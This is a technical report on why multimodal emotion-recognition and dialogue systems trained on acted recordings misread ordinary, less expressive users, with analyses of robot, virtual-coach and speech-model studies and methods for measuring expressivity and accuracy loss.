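# Robustness of multimodal dialogue and perception systems to users less expressive than their training data

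## From acted training data to ordinary users

Multimodal dialogue and perception systems estimate a person's state (annoyed, confused, content) from their face, voice and words, and usually respond to it. Each kind of input is called a *modality*, or *channel*. Developers want these systems for call centres, companion robots, tutoring, health care and cars. Many of the recordings used to train and test them come from actors, broadcasts or podcasts. Actors in particular show feelings strongly, and ordinary users often show much less. People differ in *expressivity*, which is how strongly and how often their face, voice and words change with their state. A robust system must also work for people with low expressivity.

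A user might talk with a small humanoid robot for about five minutes, mostly about animals, and enjoy the conversation and say so afterwards, yet be classified as disgusted by the robot's facial-expression software because her face stayed serious. This example is a composite, since Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) report totals for 20 people rather than single sessions in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, but mismatches of this kind were common in their study. They used a controlled laboratory to reduce visual and acoustic noise, so bad recordings are an unlikely explanation. Participants looked serious because they were concentrating.

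### The parts of the system

An *encoder* is a neural network that turns input from one channel, such as a camera frame or a slice of sound, into a list of numbers for later stages. *Fusion* combines the channels into one output. A *classifier* then assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, or a language model writes an answer. Finally, a rule chooses the response, such as passing an annoyed caller to a human agent.

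The robot used a face network called SilNet to sort camera images into six emotions. These did not include calm or attention, so the network had to assign an attentive face to one of the six. OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed the user's emotion every three turns from the text of her speech, without her tone of voice. The robot's responses followed a prompt that gave it a role (friend, expert or psychologist), a topic and an emotion to evoke. Dragut and colleagues compared the face and text assessments separately with what users said they felt.

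Speech systems are also divided into fixed classifiers and language models. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts traditional recognisers, which add a small prediction layer to an encoder, with speech language models, which take a recording and a written instruction and produce text. Software then has to match that text to a label, and the score can vary widely with the wording of the instruction.

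Current audio-visual dialogue models go further and merge nearly everything inside the language model. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one such model. A vision encoder processes sampled video frames, and an audio encoder produces one token (a vector standing for a short stretch of input) about every 160 milliseconds. Small adapter networks project the outputs of both encoders into the space the language model uses for words. The tokens then go into a single sequence in time order, with written timestamps between them. A component called the Thinker produces text from that sequence, and in this model family a Talker turns the text into speech. The model does not have to name an emotion to produce a response. Fusion happens in the layers that relate tokens to one another, and the response rule is implicit in the trained weights.

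The front end determines what information reaches the language model. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's video capacity as 400 seconds at one frame per second, and a half-second smile can fall between two frames. *HumanOmni-Speaker* (2026) therefore adds a second visual encoder that runs at 25 frames per second and tracks changes between frames. *OmniEncoder* (2026) drops the separate encoders and processes sound, images and motion jointly from the first layer. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) places input and output on one shared timeline so the model can process incoming speech while producing its own.

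Chen, Veluri and colleagues (2025), in *AV-Dialog*, add the channels together where Qwen lines them up. For each 40-millisecond step *n*, the input to their language model is the sum

input(n) = audio(n) + video(n) + text(n−1) + turn(n−1)

where the last two terms are the model's own previous outputs: its transcript of the user, and its prediction of whether the time has come to speak. A turn-taking token triggers the reply. The video term covers only the lips. It helps the model follow the right speaker in a noisy room, but a frown never gets in, which is worth remembering whenever a product description says "audio-visual".

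Even a model that receives the user's whole face may not act on what it shows. *UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine digital humans, which are animated characters that converse by voice and video. Every one scored below zero on average at addressing needs that users conveyed by face, gaze, head movement or gesture. The scoring was automated, so the exact values deserve some caution. All nine scored above zero for the overall quality of their replies.

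### Why researchers record actors

A classifier needs examples of every label, but natural recordings contain them in very unequal numbers. Batliner, Schuller and colleagues (2011) report in *The automatic recognition of emotions in speech* that the unmarked neutral state can make up 90 per cent or more of cases in such recordings. At 90 per cent, 10,000 spoken turns would include about 1,000 examples of all the other states combined. Acted recordings can be balanced by design, since 50 actors who each perform seven emotions once give 50 examples of each.

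Acting also settles the emotion label in advance. If the director asked for anger, the recording is labeled anger, and nobody has to pay listeners to label it. The actor sits near a good microphone and faces the camera. With scripted lines, the words stay the same across emotions, so differences in the sound must come from the delivery.

Ethics and privacy are also reasons to use actors. A researcher can ask an actor to portray grief or terror but cannot ethically cause either in a volunteer. An actor can agree in advance to publication, whereas a caller complaining about a bill has not agreed to that. This affects which datasets other people can use. According to Batliner and colleagues, acted data persisted even after researchers widely accepted that it could not stand in for natural speech, because natural recordings were scarce and access to them was restricted. Dragut and colleagues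 recorded the kind of user this report is about, but do not have permission to share their data.

Curation has a similar effect, even without actors. Researchers tend to keep clear examples and drop mixed or faint ones, which can raise measured performance. Batliner and colleagues cite a four-class system whose recognition rate rose from 59.2 to 77.5 per cent when its developers kept only more prototypical examples. Pan and colleagues kept 216 of 28,548 candidate clips, under one per cent. Their annotators looked for speakers who conveyed an unstated need. That criterion was sensible for their benchmark, but a person who conveys very little will rarely meet it.

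Training data for dialogue models is also scarce. Chen and colleagues had little conversational video, so they trained first on text and single-speaker recordings and only then on real dialogues. To prepare the model for noisy rooms, they used an augmentation step that mixed background noise or other voices into about 80 per cent of the samples it processed. This teaches a model to cope with noise, which is a different problem from understanding a quiet user.

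### From scripted acting to spontaneous use

*Acted data* are recordings of people told to portray a given emotion, with or without a script. Zhang and colleagues assembled 35 speech collections, of which they class 28 as acted, and 23 of those are purely scripted. Four of the English ones show the spread:

| Collection | Recording | Labels available | Hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Actors reading set sentences | Intended and perceived | 5.3 |
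| IEMOCAP | Actors in dialogue, partly scripted and partly improvised | Intended and perceived | 7.0 |
| MELD | Television dialogue | Perceived | 12.0 |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcasts | Perceived | 324.1 |

Improvisation gives IEMOCAP actors more freedom in wording and timing, but they still know that the scene calls for an emotion. The benchmark classifies MELD as "in the wild", although its speakers are television actors. The other natural collections come from talk shows, podcasts, television and online media. Most of these speakers know they have an audience, and none of the seven sources records a person alone with a machine.

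*Elicited data* are recordings of people whose reactions were provoked by a film, a task or a simulated machine. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), for example, uses conversations in which a robot explains recipes and makes four types of scripted mistake while a camera records the user's face. Any confusion the user feels is genuine. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, another common arrangement, a hidden human plays the part of the machine. The robot conversations at the start of this section are also elicited data, strictly speaking, because the robot was prompted to steer each user towards a chosen emotion.

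*Spontaneous data* come from people who were not asked to show emotion, such as customers on real service calls. These data are the closest to ordinary use and the scarcest.

The type of recording largely determines the type of label. An *intended* label is the emotion an actor was told to show, a *perceived* label is what observers see or hear, and a *self-reported* label is what the person says they felt. All three can differ for the same recording. An actor told to sound angry may sound angry to two of five listeners, sad to two and neutral to one, and may report having felt mainly tired. Zhang and colleagues keep such splits as a *soft label*, here 0.4 angry, 0.4 sad and 0.2 neutral, instead of following the usual practice of choosing one emotion.

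None of their 35 collections lists self-reports as a label source. This may not matter much for expressive speakers, because observers will often perceive what they feel. It matters a great deal for the robot's serious user, because observers who correctly described her face as neutral would miss that she was enjoying herself.

### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Write *x* for what the camera and microphone record and *y* for the person's state. Three things can then differ:

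- **P(x|y), how a state shows.** An actor portraying happiness grins, while a happy robot user may hardly move her face.
- **P(y), the *base rate*, or how often a state occurs among the people a system serves.** Anger may fill a sixth of an acted dataset and a small fraction of real service calls.
- **P(y|x), what a given signal implies.** Lowered brows that mean anger in the acted clips may mean concentration in a user working out a question.

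Bayes' rule relates these quantities: P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x). As a hypothetical example, suppose half the people in the training data are angry, and 80 per cent of them frown, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The probability that someone who frowns is angry is then 0.4 / 0.45, or 89 per cent. If only 5 per cent of users are angry and nothing else changes, that probability falls to 30 per cent. If angry users also hold back, so that only 30 per cent of them frown, and 20 per cent of the others frown because they are thinking, it falls to 7 per cent. A model that still relies on its training data would put it at 89 per cent, and would be wrong about most of the frowns it labels as anger.

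These components call for different repairs. If only the base rate has changed and the developer knows the new one, they can correct the model's probabilities arithmetically. A change in how people show their states usually requires recordings of the actual users. If the training labels were intended emotions but the product is supposed to track felt ones, the meaning of *y* has changed, and more data with the old kind of label will not help.

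Retraining on data from real users does not always recover all the accuracy a model loses when it moves from actors to users. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of actors' clips but only 50 per cent of users' clips, and training on users instead raises the second figure to 65. The 15 points regained are *transfer loss*, the part of the drop that training on data from the real users would remove. The other 15 points are *signal loss*, which remains because the users' faces, voices and words carry less information about their state. The split is only an estimate, since a small or badly labelled set of user recordings will make the signal loss look larger than it is.

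### Graceful degradation

A system shows *graceful degradation* if its performance falls gradually as its inputs get worse, and never below what the remaining channels could achieve alone. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose the robot had combined its two readings and given the face more weight than the words. For a user who was cheerfully describing her dog, the combined reading would have been worse than one based on the transcript alone.

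Chen and colleagues give an example from speech recognition in which the condition holds. When other people talked over the user, their model's word error rate on one test set was 38.8 per cent with sound and lip video together, compared with 76.3 per cent with sound only and 87.1 per cent with video only. In that case, the damage to the sound was audible. A serious face is harder to handle because the picture is sharp and complete but gives little information about the user's state. Such a channel is *uninformative* rather than missing or noisy, and an ordinary check on signal quality will pass it.

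### What a misreading costs

How much this matters depends on the application. A call centre may only need to know whether a caller is getting angry, which is a sign that the dialogue is going wrong. Batliner and colleagues also list tutoring systems that distinguish certain from uncertain students, and systems that detect stress in drivers.

In a companion, errors can damage the conversation itself. When the robot's jokes or emotional tone did not fit, some users in Dragut and colleagues' study fell back on "yes" and "no", said they did not know what to say, or changed the subject. The study does not trace those moments to particular face readings, so they show only how users react to a wrong tone, whatever its cause. Pan and colleagues give a more direct example, in which a man distressed about quitting his job says "I'm dead" and the digital human takes up whether he is joking.

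Misread expressions matter more in health care. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) found that the software's "sad" and "disgust" readings often occurred while participants were trying to understand a question or think of an answer. A robot that passed those readings to nursing staff would report low mood in patients who were only thinking, and one that stopped to console them would interrupt their answers. A robot may also raise no alert for a patient whose mood really is low but whose face shows little of it, which is probably the worse error.

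## How much less ordinary users show, and how to measure it

In the robot study, the emotions inferred from users' faces matched the ones they reported 23.8 per cent of the time, and those inferred from their words matched 45 per cent of the time. Both figures need checking before anyone bases a product design on them.

### Checking the robot study

Dragut and colleagues recruited 13 women and 7 men between 22 and 90 years old, with a mean age of 55. Each had two conversations with the robot, a Sanbot Elf, for a total of 40 dialogues. In the first, the robot aimed at a mixture of emotions, most often surprise or disgust. In the second, it always aimed at happiness. After each dialogue, the users placed their feeling on a chart with two axes (pleasant to unpleasant, high to low energy) and named it. They named happiness 14 times, calmness 9, attention 8, sadness 3 and neutrality 2, and the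 other four reports were scattered.

SilNet, the face network, returned disgust 14 times and anger 11 times. It labelled five of the eight attentive users as disgusted. It labelled one of the two neutral users as angry and the other as disgusted.

The 23.8 per cent excludes every dialogue in which the user named a state that SilNet has no label for, namely calmness, attention or neutrality. That leaves 21 dialogues, of which SilNet got 5 right. Dragut and colleagues compare this with random choice among six emotions, which would score 16.7 per cent. A program that ignored the camera and always answered "happiness" would get 14 of the 21 right, or 67 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for SilNet's accuracy runs from about 11 to 45 per cent, so SilNet may have done no better than random guessing, and it did much worse than always answering "happiness".

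The 45 per cent for the words covers all 40 dialogues, so the two published figures describe different sets of cases. The reported counts allow a like-for-like comparison:

| What the user reported | Dialogues | Face correct | Words correct | Always "happiness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of SilNet's six emotions | 21 | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Calmness, attention or neutrality | 19 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 5 | 18 | 14 |

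On the same 21 dialogues, predictions from the words beat predictions from the face by 15 to 5, a wider gap than the published figures suggest. But the word-based predictions beat the constant answer by only one dialogue, and they did badly on the quiet states that made up nearly half of the reports. Over all 40 dialogues, the interval for the accuracy of the word-based predictions is about 31 to 60 per cent, which includes the constant answer's 35 per cent. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this interval shows, because each person contributed two dialogues. The counts may also be off by a case or two, because the totals give nine reports of calmness but the rounds add up to seven.

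Some features of the design probably made the transcripts match users' reported emotions more closely. Twelve of the 14 reports of happiness came from the second round, when a language model was steering every conversation towards happy subjects, so the transcripts would look cheerful whatever the users felt. Users also had to say which emotion the robot was trying to evoke just before they said which one they had felt, and the first answer may have influenced the second. However, GPT-4 often classified users by the subject of their story rather than their present mood, which would have weakened the match. For example, it could label a user afraid for recalling a scare that they now found funny.

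SilNet's training data explain part of the face result. Its developers trained it on five collections of posed expressions. One contains ten Japanese women, another covers people aged 18 to 30, and a third has 51 people aged 21 to 66. Three experts removed pictures from the third that did not show the expression clearly enough. The developers rejected two large web collections, mainly because they contained many duplicates. The network therefore learned from clear, posed and mostly younger faces, but was then used with people as old as 90 who were thinking about what to say next.

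Dragut and colleagues infer a "poker face" effect from SilNet's errors and from users' own ratings. Nobody coded the faces by hand or measured how far they moved, so the study doesn't establish how little those users showed. Users also rated themselves nearer to "relaxed" than "energetic" (about 2.5 on a five-point scale), so some may have had little to show.

### Older adults and a virtual coach

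Human annotators give a better idea of how much expression ordinary users show. In *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach*, Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues (2023) recorded 153 healthy people with a mean age of 72 (78 in Spain, 44 in France and 31 in Norway). Each sat alone at a computer with a webcam and microphone and had two dialogues of five to ten minutes with a virtual coach, first an introduction and then a talk about eating habits. A hidden person controlled the coach, a setup known as Wizard of Oz.

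Separate teams labelled the audio and the video. Three native speakers per country listened to the audio, and two per country watched the video with the sound off. The video annotators first watched up to a minute of each person to learn what that person's face normally looked like. They then marked only expressions above an agreed minimum strength and labelled everything else neutral, including very subtle expressions.

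About 95 per cent of the labelled speech was calm, a class that also included tired and bored voices. Pleased and puzzled voices made up about 2 per cent each, and sad and tense voices together made up 0.3 per cent. In the video, about 87 per cent of frames were neutral, 11 per cent pensive and 2 per cent happy. Out of some 3.7 million frames, the annotators agreed on anger in 131 and on sadness in none.

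The labels for voice and face often differed. When listeners heard a pleased voice, people watching the silent video usually labelled the face neutral. This happened in 57 per cent of such segments in France and about 70 per cent in Spain and Norway. A system with only a camera would miss most of that pleasure. Users looked pensive mainly while speaking, in about 17 per cent of those frames compared with 3 per cent of the silent ones, which fits people working out an answer as they talk.

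Palmero and colleagues then trained models to recognise the three most common classes in each set of labels. They averaged accuracy over the classes, so guessing would score 33 per cent. For labels based on the audio, the models scored 67 per cent using the voice alone, 50 using the face, 40 using gaze and head movement, and 68 using voice and face together. For labels based on the video, during speech, they scored 68 per cent using the face, 57 using gaze and head movement, 56 using the voice, and 73 using all three. Gaze and head movement were the best single channel for recognising a pensive user, at 74 per cent compared with 58 for the face.

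These scores measure agreement with observers rather than how well any channel recovers what the users felt, and they favour whichever channel the annotators used. The models also had no access to the words. Weighting the classes equally makes the scores look more useful than they would be in a product. In 1,000 segments of this speech, about 957 would be calm and 43 pleased or puzzled. The model combining voice and face would correctly identify about 28 of those 43, but would also wrongly flag about 230 of the calm segments as pleased or puzzled.

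### Acted and spontaneous expression

Neither group of researchers asked the same people to act, so their results can't show how much weaker ordinary expression is than acted expression. Psychologists have compared the two directly, and the result differs between face and voice.

Krahmer and Swerts, in *On the Role of Acting Skills*, filmed 70 people reading sentences aloud. Some read increasingly cheerful or gloomy sentences and tried to feel what they said. Others had to act the opposite mood to the one in their sentences, and 20 of these were experienced actors or final-year drama students. Forty judges watched each person's last sentence without sound and rated the mood from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). People reading neutral sentences scored 3.56.

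| Speakers | Positive mood | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting | 4.69 | 3.29 |
| Acting, without training | 4.70 | 2.89 |
| Acting, with experience | 5.71 | 2.40 |

The experienced actors' cheerful faces were about twice as far from neutral as those of people who weren't acting, and their gloomy faces about four times as far. Yet the people who weren't acting reported the largest difference in mood between the cheerful and gloomy conditions, even though their expressions were, if anything, the weakest. The actors had to override the words they were reading, however, which may have led them to exaggerate.

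Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, filmed 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese people as they retold events in which they had felt one of eight emotions, and later as they posed those emotions. Observers from the same country then chose among the eight labels, where guessing would score 12.5 per cent. Dutch observers were right on 32 per cent of the posed clips and 19 per cent of the spontaneous ones, and Chinese observers on 40 and 19 per cent. Dutch observers recognised posed anger 37 per cent of the time and spontaneous anger 17 per cent.

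Observers also recognised negative emotions better than positive ones when people posed them, but worse when the expressions were spontaneous. A developer who tests on posed faces may therefore expect a system to be best at recognising negative emotions, although these are harder to recognise on ordinary faces. The size of the gap is less certain, because the Dutch speakers rated their feelings at 5.6 out of 10 while retelling an event, compared with 8.0 for the event itself. Speech also moved their mouths in the spontaneous clips, whereas they were silent in the posed ones.

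Posed speech sounds only somewhat more emotional than spontaneous speech. For *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017) gathered 1,877 single-sentence clips from 23 collections, and six listeners rated the emotional intensity of each from 0 to 4. Posed clips averaged 1.58 and spontaneous ones 1.28, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen posed clip would sound more intense than a randomly chosen spontaneous one only about 61 per cent of the time. The gap with everyday speech is probably larger, since the researchers searched long recordings for the passages most likely to contain emotion.

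Emotion can also be clear in spontaneous speech. Juslin and colleagues played 60 spontaneous clips to 17 listeners, who chose among nine answers. The most popular answer drew 72 per cent of listeners for high-intensity clips, 58 per cent for medium ones and 46 per cent for low ones. These figures measure only how far listeners agreed, because nobody knew for certain what many of the speakers had felt. Still, they suggest that ordinary users' emotions are hard to hear because they are expressed with low intensity, and that an angry caller who has stopped holding back may be as clear as an actor.

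Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, asked trained actors and untrained people to re-enact 80 short phrases from emotional radio interviews, keeping the words constant. The standard deviation of pitch was 23 Hz in the original interviews, 31 Hz in the actors' versions and 33 Hz in the untrained people's. Listeners picked the right emotion out of four in 46, 45 and 43 per cent of cases respectively, so they recognised emotion in the flatter original speech about as well overall. However, acted anger was easier to recognise than real anger, while real joy and sadness were easier to recognise than the actors' versions. Some of the performers' extra pitch variation may have come from reading a script aloud.

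Hiring amateurs doesn't prevent exaggeration in the voice, although Krahmer and Swerts found that it helped with faces. They also mention a follow-up in which Czech judges, who couldn't understand the Dutch sentences, rated the clips from sound alone, picture alone and both together. The judges rated the acted clips as stronger in all three conditions, with the biggest difference for picture alone. These experiments suggest that developers should worry about exaggeration in the face before exaggeration in the voice.

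### Who shows less, and why

Talking to a machine seems by itself to make people less expressive. Palmero and colleagues attribute this to the limited emotional capacity of artificial agents, which gives people little reason to express themselves to them. Dragut and colleagues suggest that users treat the conversation as a test, or don't find it natural to talk to a robot. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group compared how the same users behave with a machine and with a person.

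People may also hold back because of *display rules*, the social norms about which feelings to show, to whom and how strongly. For example, a customer may keep an even voice with a call-centre agent and swear after hanging up. Juslin and colleagues point out that many spontaneous recordings come from settings such as group discussions, where speakers regulate their voices in this way, and that intense expression may be more common in private or in extreme situations.

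Age matters too, since earlier work reviewed by Palmero and colleagues found less intense facial and vocal expressions in older people than in younger ones. We can't tell from their own recordings how much of the calm came from age, because no younger group talked to the same coach. The participants were also volunteers who talked about what they ate and spent a good deal of time waiting for the hidden operator to respond, so younger people might have looked just as neutral.

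In Parkinson's disease, the facial muscles often move less and more slowly, a symptom called facial masking or hypomimia, and the voice can become quiet and monotonous. The person may still feel emotions as strongly as before. This is the clearest case of low expressivity with a physical cause, and changing the topic or the robot will not restore the missing movement.

Some autistic people use facial expression less often in conversation, and some use it in ways that other people find hard to interpret. Autistic people differ so much that a diagnosis is little help in predicting how a particular user will appear on camera.

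Culture affects both how people express emotion and how annotators label it. In the coach recordings, annotators heard slight excitement in about 30 per cent of French speech segments but only 3 to 4 per cent of Spanish and Norwegian ones. French users also looked happy more often. However, each country had its own annotators, and Palmero and colleagues calibrated only the video teams against each other. The French speakers may have been livelier, or the French annotators may have been quicker to label speech as excited.

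### Showing less and showing differently

Ordinary users may show a feeling less strongly than actors do, or show it differently. For example, one user may smile only faintly when pleased, while another may lower her brows while enjoying a hard question. Age can cause both differences, because movements may become smaller and loss of muscle tone can make a resting face look sad or angry. Voices also differ in more than strength. When Juslin and colleagues compared posed and spontaneous clips matched for intensity, mildly happy spontaneous speakers used a narrower pitch range than actors, and mildly angry ones spoke faster.

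Facial measurements can separate the two. Take a state that the user has reported, such as happiness, and list how far each facial movement rises above that user's own resting level. Call this list *m*, and call the matching average from the training set *t*. Then compute

strength = (m · t) / (t · t)

similarity = (m · t) / (|m| |t|)

where m · t means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and |m| is the length of the list treated as an arrow (the square root of m · m). A strength of 1 means the user shows as much of the trained pattern as the training speakers did. A similarity of 1 means the movements have the same proportions, whatever their size. Low strength with high similarity is showing less. Low similarity is showing differently.

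### Measuring a user's expressivity

The measurements should come from ordinary use of the product, with its own camera and microphone. A few minutes on a dull subject won't reveal much about how expressive a user is, so the session needs some variety, including a moment or two that would normally get a reaction. Expressiveness should be measured separately for speaking and listening, because talking itself moves the face.

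Facial expression is usually measured in *action units*, each a standard movement of one muscle or small group of muscles, such as raising the corners of the lips or lowering the brows. Software estimates the intensity of each from video, commonly on a scale from 0 to 5. The useful measure is the range of a user's intensities, for example the 95th percentile minus the median. With an average, permanently low brows would register as a constant frown. Someone should also check a sample of frames by eye, since the software may work less well on faces unlike those it was trained on. Palmero and colleagues found no older adults in any existing dataset for estimating gaze.

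Juslin and colleagues measured the range of pitch and loudness in the voice as the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles, which keeps a single shout or cough from dominating the result. They standardised men's and women's voices separately. Pitch range is best expressed in semitones, 12 × log2(upper / lower), so that high and low voices are comparable.

Human annotators are needed to measure the share of neutral turns, and they should first see or hear some of the user's normal behaviour, as the coach study's video annotators did. The threshold for marking a turn as emotional rather than neutral has to be the same for every user and for the training set. If one team marks a faint smile as happy and another marks it as neutral, their results can't be compared.

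Each range then becomes a standardised difference:

z = (user's value − training mean) / training standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation should be calculated across training speakers, using one value per speaker, and the same software must process the user's recordings and the training recordings. A z of −2 means the user is two standard deviations below the training mean. This measures the mismatch the model will face, not the user's personality, because an actor performing seven emotions will have a wider range than almost anyone in casual conversation.

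These measurements should be made for each user before any averaging. In the coach study, the face model's accuracy on the video labels varied far more between groups of test users (a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points) than between repeated training runs (about 0.05 points).

### A worked example

Take an example with invented numbers, in which a 74-year-old woman spends ten minutes with a companion robot whose face and voice models were trained on acted clips. Her pitch runs from 180 Hz at the 20th percentile to 229 Hz at the 80th, a range of 12 × log2(229 / 180), or 4.2 semitones.

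| Measure | Training mean | Training SD | Her value | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of lip-corner raising (0–5) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −2.5 |
| Range of brow lowering (0–5) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Pitch range (semitones) | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Loudness range (decibels) | 12.0 | 3.0 | 10.5 | −0.5 |

Annotators also mark 80 per cent of her turns as neutral, against 15 per cent in the training clips. The difference of 65 percentage points is clearer than a z-score here, because a share can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent.

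Her smile is much smaller than those in the model's training data, but her frown is close to normal size. A single score for "facial expressivity" would average the two and hide how small her smile is. Her voice is slightly flat but otherwise ordinary, so it is probably a better signal than her face.

A woman talking about her grandson says she feels happy. Compared with her resting face, her lip corners rise by 0.6, her cheeks rise by 0.3 and her brows lower by 0.5. The training averages for these movements in happiness are 2.0, 1.5 and 0. The strength of her expression is (1.2 + 0.45) / 6.25, or 0.26, and its similarity to the training average is 0.79. Another happy user, with movements of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, also has a strength of 0.26, but a similarity of 1.00. If the developer multiplied both users' movements by four, the second user would look much like the happy people in the training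 set, but the woman would have a broad smile and a heavy frown.

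## How much accuracy is lost with ordinary users

In *Performance Gaps in Acted and Naturalistic Speech*, Kawaoto, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a speech model trained on actors. Choosing among four emotions, it was right on 74 per cent of actors' clips but only 38 per cent of podcast clips. They had matched the two sets of recordings for size and mix of emotions, so neither explains the gap. Training the model on podcasts instead raised its accuracy on podcast clips to 47 per cent, so most of the loss remained.

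### Splitting the loss

Write A for acted recordings, R for recordings of real users, and A→R for the score of a model trained on A and tested on R. Two training sets and two test sets give four scores:

| | Tested on actors | Tested on users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on actors | A→A | A→R |
| Trained on users | R→A | R→R |

The whole drop is A→A minus A→R. Subtracting R→R and adding it back splits the drop in two:

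A→A − A→R = (A→A − R→R) + (R→R − A→R)

The first bracket is the signal loss and the second is the transfer loss. R→A isn't in the formula, but it is a useful check. If a model trained on users does well on actors, it has learned how the emotions look or sound, and its errors on users probably come from faint signals or doubtful labels.

To measure the split, a developer would:

1. Keep only the labels that both sets contain.
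2. Set some people aside for testing, so that nobody appears in both training and test data.
3. Trim the training sets until they have the same number of clips in each class.
4. Train the same model on each set with the same settings, several times over.
5. Test every model on both test sets, and compute confidence intervals by resampling people rather than clips.

Published comparisons usually skip some of these steps, and most of the resulting distortions look like signal loss.

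Accuracies from tests with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable, because guessing is right 25 per cent of the time with four classes and 12.5 per cent with eight. Dividing (accuracy − chance) by (1 − chance) adjusts for this. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0.33 with four classes and 0.43 with eight.

Acted clips are often labeled with the emotion the actor intended, while everyday speech is usually labeled with the emotion listeners perceived. If three of five listeners hear anger and two hear little emotion, the clip is labeled angry, and a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong even though it agrees with two of the listeners. Even a very good model would lose accuracy this way.

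**Class balance.** Many studies report F1, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. The same detector can score a lower F1 when the class it detects is rarer. Suppose a detector finds 60 per cent of angry clips and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If 200 of 1,000 clips are angry, it makes 120 correct alarms and 80 false ones, for an F1 of 60. If only 60 are angry, it makes 36 correct alarms and 94 false ones, and its F1 falls to 38.

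**Recording quality.** Acted clips sound cleaner than recordings of ordinary users, which also affects accuracy. To measure this effect, a developer can play the acted clips through the product's own microphone or telephone line and test again. Any drop from the original score is due to the audio rather than to how expressive the users are.

Accuracy can drop sharply even between two acted collections. In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on CREMA-D and tested them on RAVDESS, both scripted collections in English. With the speech encoder WavLM, accuracy fell from 71.4 per cent on CREMA-D to 32.3 per cent on RAVDESS. With TRILLsson, an encoder built to capture how people speak rather than what they say, it fell from 79.7 to 72.4 per cent. The researchers kept only the emotions shared by their collections,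 so mismatched labels don't explain the drop.

A 39-point drop can therefore occur even when no ordinary users are tested. It makes sense to add a second acted collection as a control. If a model does as badly on unfamiliar actors as on ordinary users, it is failing on new recordings in general, and low expressivity may explain little of the drop.

### An early measurement

Researchers have known about this problem for more than twenty years. Batliner, Fischer and colleagues (2002), in *How to find trouble in communication*, compared three sets of German speech about making appointments. In the first, one experienced actor spoke 1,240 neutral turns and 96 angry ones, for which he imagined that the booking system was failing. In the second, 19 ordinary people each read out 50 neutral and 50 angry sentences. In the third, 24 people talked for about half an hour to what they believed was an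 automatic system. A hidden operator followed a fixed script of misunderstandings and irrelevant replies, such as refusing a 4 a.m. appointment that nobody had requested, and some users ended up insulting the system.

The classifiers used only prosody (the pitch, loudness and timing of speech), with 91 measurements for each word. They classified 95.4 per cent of words correctly for the actor, 77.4 per cent for the readers and 73.2 per cent for the users, who thought they were talking to a machine. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each group and did not test the actor's classifier on the users. The 22-point difference between the actor and the users is therefore mainly due to weaker prosodic cues in the users' speech.

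About 94 per cent of the actor's words were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored almost as well as the classifier's 95.4 per cent. Giving the two classes equal weight changes the three results to 93.6, 76.8 and 73.0 per cent. The overall drop is about the same, and it's clearer that the classifier could recognise the actor's anger.

Most of that drop, about 17 points, came between the one professional actor and the 19 amateur readers, who were also performing. Accuracy fell about 4 more points between the readers and real exchanges with a machine. Much of the first classifier's success may have come from learning one man's consistent way of sounding angry.

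The last task also used different labels. For the actor and the readers, the classifier separated angry speech from neutral speech. For the users, it separated words with audible peculiarities, such as strong emphasis, over-careful articulation or drawn-out syllables, from words without them. The annotators identified these peculiarities by ear, from much the same properties of the sound that the classifier measured. Recognising the irritation itself would probably have been harder, so accuracy would likely have been below 73 per cent. Batliner and colleagues concluded that developers should look for signs of trouble in the conversation rather than for anger.

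### Fine-tuned speech language models

Much larger models still show a wide gap. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model with about 7 billion parameters, separately on each of their 35 collections. Macro-F1 averaged 66.0 on the acted collections and 40.1 on those they class as "in the wild".

A shortage of training data doesn't explain the lower figure. Ten test results stayed below 40, five for acted data and five for natural data. The acted results all came from collections of fewer than 1,500 clips, but the natural results came from collections of 400 to 213,000 clips, including hundreds of hours of podcasts.

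The averages can't separate signal loss from transfer loss, because each model met only its own kind of speech. For four English collections, however, Zhang and colleagues trained on each and tested on all four. Take CREMA-D, in which actors read set sentences, as A and the television dialogue of MELD as R:

- A→A (trained and tested on CREMA-D) = 91.1
- R→R (trained and tested on MELD) = 39.3
- A→R (trained on CREMA-D, tested on MELD) = 30.7

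Accuracy falls by 60.4 points, from 91.1 to 30.7. Training on the right kind of speech would raise it to 39.3, recovering the 8.6 points of transfer loss, or about a seventh of the drop. The other 51.8 points are signal loss.

The fourth score supports this reading. The model trained on MELD scored 86.6 on CREMA-D, which is 47 points higher than on MELD itself and 17 points higher than the same model scored on CREMA-D without fine-tuning. It had evidently learned something about how emotions sound, and MELD was hard because of its clips and their labels.

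I would still not quote 51.8 as the cost of natural speech.

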